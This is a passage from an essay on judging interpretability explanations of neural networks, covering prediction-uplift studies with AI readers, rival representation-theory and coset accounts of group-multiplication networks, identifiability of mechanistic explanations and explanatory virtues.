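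An AI reader may also ignore the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the answers of text classifiers, such as one that guesses people's professions from their biographies. The classifiers were wrong on half of the test inputs, so a reader who always gave the correct answer would score 50%. Yet on several datasets, readers given only the category names scored above 70%. They apparently solved the task themselves and happened to make many of the same mistakes as the classifier.

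The content of the explanation then made little difference. One method linked "dentist" to terms like "D.D.S." and "teeth". Another listed words about professors and scholarship as evidence against "dentist". Both methods had the same average score, 71.2%, on the set of professions that included dentists.

Poché and colleagues hid the category names behind labels such as "Class_0" so that the readers would have to use the explanations. But an explanation that only revealed which name belonged to which label beat every other concept-based method they tested. They recommend that future experiments include a baseline like this, more of the classifier's mistakes, and several different AI readers.

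Mayne and colleagues report a more positive result. They asked 18 language models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and had each model explain its answer. Five other models then predicted its answers for patients who differed from the original in at most two details. The explanations raised the accuracy of these predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement.

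But most of this uplift didn't depend on special knowledge of the model. When Mayne and colleagues replaced the model's own explanations with ones from models in other families that had given the same answer, between 88% and 95% of the gain remained. They take the small advantage of self-explanations as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves.

Between 5% and 15% of the time, a model's explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. For example, GPT-5.2 was given a scenario in which a self-driving car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women swapped places, the model chose to swerve.

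The study closest to mechanistic interpretability found no uplift. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system that looks for odd behaviour in language models and tests its causes by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. The code's variables were named "max" and "min", which misleadingly suggested a range. When the system renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 attempts.

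Karvonen and colleagues then gave an AI predictor the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. The predictor could also use one of three tools that translate a model's internal values into words or labelled features. None of the tools improved predictions over the conversation alone, for either of the two models studied or with any of the three predictors. The tools sometimes supplied useful information and sometimes misled the predictor. Their outputs usually mentioned both the edited detail and the behaviour, but hardly ever stated that one caused the other. One tool's outputs stated this for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

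The same kinds of tool had helped in earlier tests, where researchers trained a model to hide a particular quirk. The negative result also concerns descriptions of a model's internal values on one text, rather than a rewriting of its weights. Still, it shows that a tool can provide a lot of information about a network's insides without making the network easier to predict.

### Prediction without explanation

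If uplift were all that mattered, a perfect copy of a network would be the best explanation of it, because anyone who can run the copy on the test inputs will predict every output without knowing how the network works. A long list of examples can also help people predict the outputs. With thousands of patches of forest and the network's answers for them, people could look up the patch most similar to a new one and predict the same answer.

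A well-designed experiment deals with part of this problem. A list of examples gives no uplift if both groups get those same examples, and a copy that nobody can run during the test is only a source of more examples.

We can also ask for predictions under changed conditions, much as Woodward expects an explanation to answer what-if questions. An emulator that reproduces only the outputs of the ten-weight network can't predict what happens without Q. A list of examples, such as the full input-output table, doesn't help predict outputs for numbers outside its range. These questions also show that "it picks the smaller number" is an empty answer, even though it is enough to predict every ordinary output. In general, a network's ordinary answers are a poor test of an explanation of its accuracy, because someone who knows only that the network is accurate can already predict most of them.

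But a copy that includes the weights passes even the harder test, because we can delete Q in the copy, run it and read off the result. Karvonen and colleagues let their predictors read the model's internal values but not change anything, since a predictor that could intervene would be running the experiment instead of predicting its result. They acknowledge that in practice anyone with access to the model could run the experiment.

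So uplift can distinguish an explanation from a working copy only if we limit what readers may calculate. Such a limit is well justified, since de Regt's criterion of intelligibility is also about what people can foresee without exact calculation. But somebody has to decide how much time and paper to allow, and that decision may change which of two descriptions ranks higher. For example, a reader might predict better with a rough summary than with an exact tree when given a minute per question, but better with the tree when given an hour.

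### Explanation without uplift

A correct explanation can also give little or no uplift. The questions may be so easy that people can answer them from examples alone, as with new pairs for the ten-weight network. The network's answers may also be partly random. Mayne and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B sometimes gives different answers to the same question, so even someone who always knew its most likely answer could achieve only 78% of the possible improvement.

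When a description doesn't help someone predict the network, the reason is often the reader's background. Bin Rawshan and colleagues kept 340 people and excluded 300 who failed a simple comprehension check. Including those 300 would probably have lowered the scores without making the trees and formulas any less accurate. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, recommends prediction tests with a no-explanation baseline, but warns that an explanation that is clear to interpretability researchers may mean nothing to a doctor who uses the network, and vice versa.

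One could argue that uplift measures readers rather than explanations. A correct account of how an engine works is still correct if a small child can't follow it, and on the ontic conception an explanation needs no reader at all. This is a fair objection to treating uplift as a necessary condition, because zero uplift in one group doesn't show that a description is wrong or that it would fail with other readers.

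The best reply is to let the defender of the description choose the readers. If a description explains something people can understand, its defender should be able to say what training and how much time readers would need, and then test people who have both. Some school algebra and a few minutes should be enough for the subtraction in the ten-weight network. For the decision tree with more than seven million nodes, it is hard to think of anyone who would predict the forest network better because they had the whole tree.

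## What decides between faithful explanations that disagree?

Two descriptions can both help people predict a network's behavior and still disagree about how it works. Sometimes an experiment shows that one of them is wrong. In other cases both are partly right, or they answer different questions. One instructive disagreement concerns small networks that learned to combine permutations (rearrangements of a set of objects).

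### A group of shuffles

We can shuffle three cards in a row, A B C, in six ways, counting the shuffle that leaves them alone. Doing one shuffle after another always has the same effect as some single shuffle. For example, swapping the first two cards and then the last two turns ABC into BAC and then BCA, which is the same as moving the first card to the end. Doing the swaps in the opposite order gives ACB and then CAB, so the order matters.

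The six shuffles form a group. A group is a set in which any two members combine to give a member, one member changes nothing, and for every member, some member undoes it. When we combine three in a row, we must also get the same result whichever neighbouring two we combine first. The hours on a clock face form a group under addition, in which 9 + 5 = 2.

Five cards can be shuffled in 120 ways. The networks receive two shuffles and must output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing both in order, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. They have one layer of 128 hidden neurons. Each neuron has 360 numbers, one for each possible first shuffle, second shuffle and answer. It adds the numbers for the two shuffles it receives and applies a ReLU, then multiplies the result by each answer's number to raise or lower that answer's score.

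### Multiplying matrices or following cards

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) explained these networks with representation theory, the branch of mathematics that turns the members of a group into matrices. We can write each shuffle of three cards as a 3 × 3 matrix of 0s and 1s, where each 1 marks a card's old and new positions. Multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. A 1 on the diagonal marks a card that stays in place, so the diagonal adds up to 3 for the shuffle that changes nothing and to 1 or 0 for every other shuffle.

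The proposed algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up the matrices of the two input shuffles.
2. Multiply them to get the matrix of the combined shuffle.
3. For each possible answer, multiply this by the matrix that undoes the answer, and add up the diagonal. The right answer scores highest, because undoing it puts every card back in its place.

The networks seemed to use smaller matrices called irreducible representations, which don't split into simpler ones. The main network in the study used two of the seven kinds that exist for five cards. One is a single number, +1 if a shuffle takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number, and the other is a 4 × 4 matrix called the standard representation. Together, these explained 84.8% of the variation in the output scores. Chughtai and colleagues could also recover the combined shuffle's 4 × 4 matrix from the neurons' values. When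 they removed the part of those values that corresponded to this matrix, the network did worse than random guessing.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained networks of the same design on the same task and reached a different conclusion. Their explanation uses subgroups, which are smaller groups inside a group. The shuffles that leave the first card where it is form a subgroup, because combining two of them also leaves it there. Combining every member of a subgroup with the same shuffle gives a coset. With three cards, this subgroup has three cosets. Each contains the two shuffles that put the first card in a given position, so knowing a shuffle's coset means knowing where that card goes.

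Almost every neuron's input numbers depended on cosets of some subgroup. In a simplified example, a neuron tests whether the combined shuffle moves the card in position 5 to position 1. Suppose the first shuffle moves that card to position p, and the second moves the card in position q to position 1. The combined shuffle moves the card from 5 to 1 if p = q. The neuron's number is 2p − 6 for the first shuffle and 6 − 2q for the second, so the sum is 2(p − q), which is zero only when p = q.

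The ReLU also turns negative sums into zero, so a second neuron computes 2(q − p). The two outputs add up to the absolute value, as in the two-neuron network. If the result isn't zero, the neurons raise the scores of all the shuffles that do *not* move the card from 5 to 1. There are 25 such tests, one for each pair of positions, and only the right answer has its score raised by every test that rules something out.

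The two algorithms can produce the same scores because adding up the diagonal in step 3 counts the cards that the combined shuffle and a possible answer send to the same place, and the 25 tests in effect count the same thing. Stander and colleagues explained the match between the scores and representation theory in a similar way. They found no evidence that the networks multiplied matrices, apart from the +1 or −1. They also argued that the explanations aren't equivalent, since the group has 156 subgroups but only seven irreducible representations.

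*Math for AI safety* (2026) separates the theorem that the representation algorithm gives the right answers from the empirical question of whether trained networks use it. The same distinction applies to the coset algorithm, so checking the mathematics could not settle the dispute.

### Turning the explanations into proofs

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) tried to turn each explanation into a compact proof of a network's accuracy. In the process, they found a pattern that both teams had missed.

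With three cards, each shuffle corresponds to a rotation or reflection of an equilateral triangle, which rearranges the corners just as the shuffle rearranges the cards. With five cards, the 4 × 4 matrices similarly rearrange five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space. A neuron's number for a shuffle depends on where the shuffle's matrix sends one of these points. The number is therefore a mixture of the matrix's entries, as representation theory predicts. It is also the same for all shuffles that send the point to the same place, and those shuffles form a coset.

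So each team had found a real property of the neurons. Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's input numbers have both properties exactly when they follow this pattern. But neither team had fully explained how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues had not worked out how the ReLUs multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues had said little about the output numbers and had not explained why the neurons use particular values rather than others that also cancel when p = q.

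We can see the difference by counting what each account leaves open for a neuron that uses the standard representation. These are rough counts based on the definitions in the three papers, while the accuracies are averages over 100 networks:

| Account | Left open, out of 360 numbers | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Representations | 48 numbers | No useful guarantee |
| Cosets | About 125 numbers, mostly output numbers | 0% |
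| Both, with the five points | A choice of two points and their scale | 50.4% |

The combined account leads to a short proof because it implies a symmetry. In a network that follows the account exactly, an answer's score depends only on how it differs from the right answer, whichever two shuffles the network is given. The proof therefore checks only one of the 14,400 questions and calculates a limit on how far the real network departs from the ideal one. This took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every question.

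The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was near 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the rest. By examining the failures, Wu and colleagues found that they hadn't understood 45 of the 100 networks, which departed from their account, for example by leaving out some pairs of points. The average guarantee for the other 55 was 91.7%.

The 0% for cosets is much weaker evidence because, as Wu and colleagues point out, whoever translates an informal explanation into a proof may make unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions. The coset pattern was present in all the networks they examined, including the 45 that their own account didn't fit.

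Wu and colleagues also showed that the earlier interventions couldn't determine which explanation was right. Stander and colleagues had swapped the two sets of input numbers, reversed their signs and replaced the ReLU with the absolute value, and each result agreed with the coset account. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on networks that add whole numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 53. Because 53 is prime, the group formed by these remainders has no subgroups that a network could use, so the coset account can't be true of these networks. The results nevertheless followed the same pattern. The absolute value improved the network in both cases, although Stander and colleagues had listed that improvement as evidence against the representation algorithm.

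The combined account also explains why networks learn the standard representation much more often than another with matrices of the same size, though it was not designed to explain this. The standard representation needs only five points, and so at least 25 neurons for all the pairs, while the other needs ten points and at least 100 neurons.

Later theory supports part of this picture. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that training drives each neuron towards a single irreducible representation, with matching patterns in its input and output numbers. The theorem covers neurons that square their input instead of applying a ReLU, in networks that see every question in training, so it doesn't show that the 45 unexplained networks must have the same mechanism.

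### How many explanations can pass?

The group dispute involved two explanations, but there may be far more. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) calls a mechanistic explanation identifiable if it is the only one that passes a given set of tests. The term comes from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data determine a single set of parameter values.

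They examined two ways of finding explanations. In "where-then-what", researchers start with a circuit, a subset of the neurons and connections that gives the right outputs by itself, then work out what each neuron in it computes. In "what-then-where", researchers start with an algorithm and look for neurons that behave like its variables under interchange interventions.

Méloux and colleagues' first network has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes "exclusive or". It is small enough that they could check every circuit, and 85 circuits gave perfect outputs. Each had an average of 535.8 consistent ways to label its neurons as logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also worked in the other direction, from algorithm to network, but tested only two algorithms: "at least one input is true, but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first".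 Both passed perfectly, in a total of 159 placements.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for where-then-what, and from 8 to 3,700 for what-then-where. None of the networks had exactly one where-then-what explanation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four tasks. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

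Some of this variety comes from lenient tests. A circuit passes if it works when we delete everything else, even if the complete network depends on other parts. These counts exclude the flexible alignment maps that can make almost any algorithm fit.

Some of it also comes from having to label every neuron true or false. Suppose we build a network for "exclusive or" with three hidden neurons. The first adds the two inputs, the second computes ReLU(sum − 1), and the third computes ReLU(1 − sum). The output is ½ plus half the first neuron, minus 1½ times the second, minus half the third:

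| Inputs | First neuron | Second neuron | Third neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Two different explanations fit every row. If we count both 1 and 2 as "true", the first neuron is an OR gate, and the output is true when the first neuron is true and the second is false. If we count only 2 as "true", the first neuron is an AND gate, and the output is true when all three neurons are false.

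Now give the network the inputs 0 and 1, and set the first neuron to 0. If that neuron is an OR gate, we have switched it off and the output should fall to 0. If it is an AND gate, it was already off and the output should stay at 1. The actual output is ½. Both labels were approximations, and "it adds the inputs" is better than either. As with the shuffles, a more detailed description replaces two that seemed to conflict.

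We can't expect all 45,543 explanations to merge in this way. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that simplicity can choose among them, since it would be odd to reject a completely different explanation because it uses one more neuron.

### Explanatory virtues

Philosophers of science have long asked how to choose between theories that fit the same evidence. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) collects their answers into a list of explanatory virtues, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. The list supplements the paper's four conditions for a valid explanation. A written-out forward pass meets those conditions, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi say it is not a good explanation, mainly because it is no simpler than the network.

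Three of the virtues are especially relevant here:

- **Accuracy** is P(x | E), the probability that the explanation E gives to the data x it was meant to explain.
- **Conciseness** is a short description length, |E|_B, for a reader who already knows the background theory B.
- **Hard-to-varyness** means that no small edit to E would improve the score hv(E) = log P(x | E) − k(E), where k(E) measures the explanation's complexity.

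The idea of being hard to vary comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who illustrates it with the seasons. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter is sad while her daughter visits Hades each year. We could replace the characters and still make the same predictions. The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere leans towards the sun for half the year. If we change or remove the tilt, the predictions go wrong.

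If we measure complexity in bits and use logarithms to base 2, hv(E) is the negative of the total that the minimum description length principle minimizes. The new step is that we compare an explanation only with its close neighbours. This helps us detect unnecessary parts, but two very different explanations can both be better than all their neighbours, and then we can't choose between them by hard-to-varyness alone.

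In the group case, accuracy depends on which data we want to explain. Both algorithms predict the networks' answers perfectly. For the 360 numbers in each neuron, the combined account is more accurate for the 55 networks that follow it, because it leaves so little unspecified. For the other 45, some of its claims are false, while the two earlier accounts are true but incomplete.

How concise an explanation is depends on what the reader already knows. "Each neuron uses one irreducible representation" is short for someone who knows representation theory, but long if we have to explain the theory first. Someone who knows only about cards would find the coset account shorter. Nobody has calculated the description lengths in this dispute, and which account is shorter could change with the background theory we assume.

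The coset account, as first stated, is too easy to vary. We could replace the neuron's values with many others that cancel when p = q, and the account gives no reason to prefer the real ones. The combined account is harder to vary, because giving the neurons unrelated reference directions would break the symmetry that lets one question stand for all the rest. It was also fruitful, which is another of the virtues, because it solved the puzzle about the two representations.

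The virtues therefore favour the combined account for the 55 networks. But they don't determine how to rank a precise account of about half the networks against a vaguer one that covers all of them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that virtues can conflict and that researchers may weigh them according to their purpose. They also rate compact proofs highly as a way of judging explanations, but Jaburi helped write the paper that used them on the group networks, so this endorsement isn't independent.

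### One right explanation or several?

When several explanations pass the same tests, one could conclude that at most one is right and that the tests are too weak. A pluralist could instead accept several, arguing that they answer different questions. Méloux and colleagues tried to rule out an easy pluralist answer by fixing both the behaviour to be explained and the method of simplifying it. They also say that uniqueness might not matter if we only want to predict or control the network.

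Which explanation to choose can depend on the question, as it does for networks that add hours on a clock face. Researchers have found two mechanisms in these networks, known as the clock and the pizza. Both place the hours around a circle. To add 3 and 5, the clock mechanism adds their angles to get 8. The pizza mechanism finds the point halfway between 3 and 5, which lies towards 4. Every pair that adds up to 8 has its halfway point on the line through 4 and 10, so the network can determine the answer from which line the point is on.

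These are rival answers to the question of how a particular part of a network combines two numbers, and we can test them. The hours 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their halfway point is the centre of the circle, which lies on the line for every even answer. The pizza mechanism should therefore have trouble with opposite numbers, and the clock mechanism should not. (Wu and colleagues mention a weakness of this kind as the reason why some networks need several circles.)

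McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, ask instead what all such networks have in common. They conclude that each neuron responds to a set of similar candidate answers that includes the right one, and the network picks the candidate on which the neurons agree. They compare the clock and the pizza to two programs that carry out the same search with different data structures. One account can explain the accuracy of both, though this doesn't make them the same mechanism.

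The group dispute fits neither view perfectly. Stander and colleagues denied that the networks multiply matrices as Chughtai and colleagues had claimed, and even a pluralist can't say both sides are right about that. But each account is better for some questions. We can use the cosets to see directly which answers a network would confuse without a certain pair of neurons, but we need representation theory if we want one algorithm that also covers addition modulo 53, where there are no useful cosets.

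The best evidence that at most one of two explanations is right would be an intervention where they predict different results and only one prediction is correct. If two circuits can each do a task alone, we could remove each one separately from the complete network. If removing the first ruins the output and removing the second changes nothing, the network relies on the first. If the output is ruined only when both are removed, the network has a backup, and a full explanation should include both circuits.

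Two accounts support pluralism when they follow from the same detailed mechanism and each makes a different question easier to answer. The five points did this for the neurons' input numbers. Two accounts don't support pluralism if they merely pass the same weak test, as the OR and AND labels did before we changed the neuron's value.

Méloux and colleagues also raise the possibility that no evidence could decide between two explanations, and compare this with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian forms of mechanics. For a small network, this is less troubling than it sounds, because we know all the weights and can set any neuron to any value. If two complete accounts predict the same result for every such change, they don't disagree about the mechanism, and we can use whichever makes our question easier to answer.
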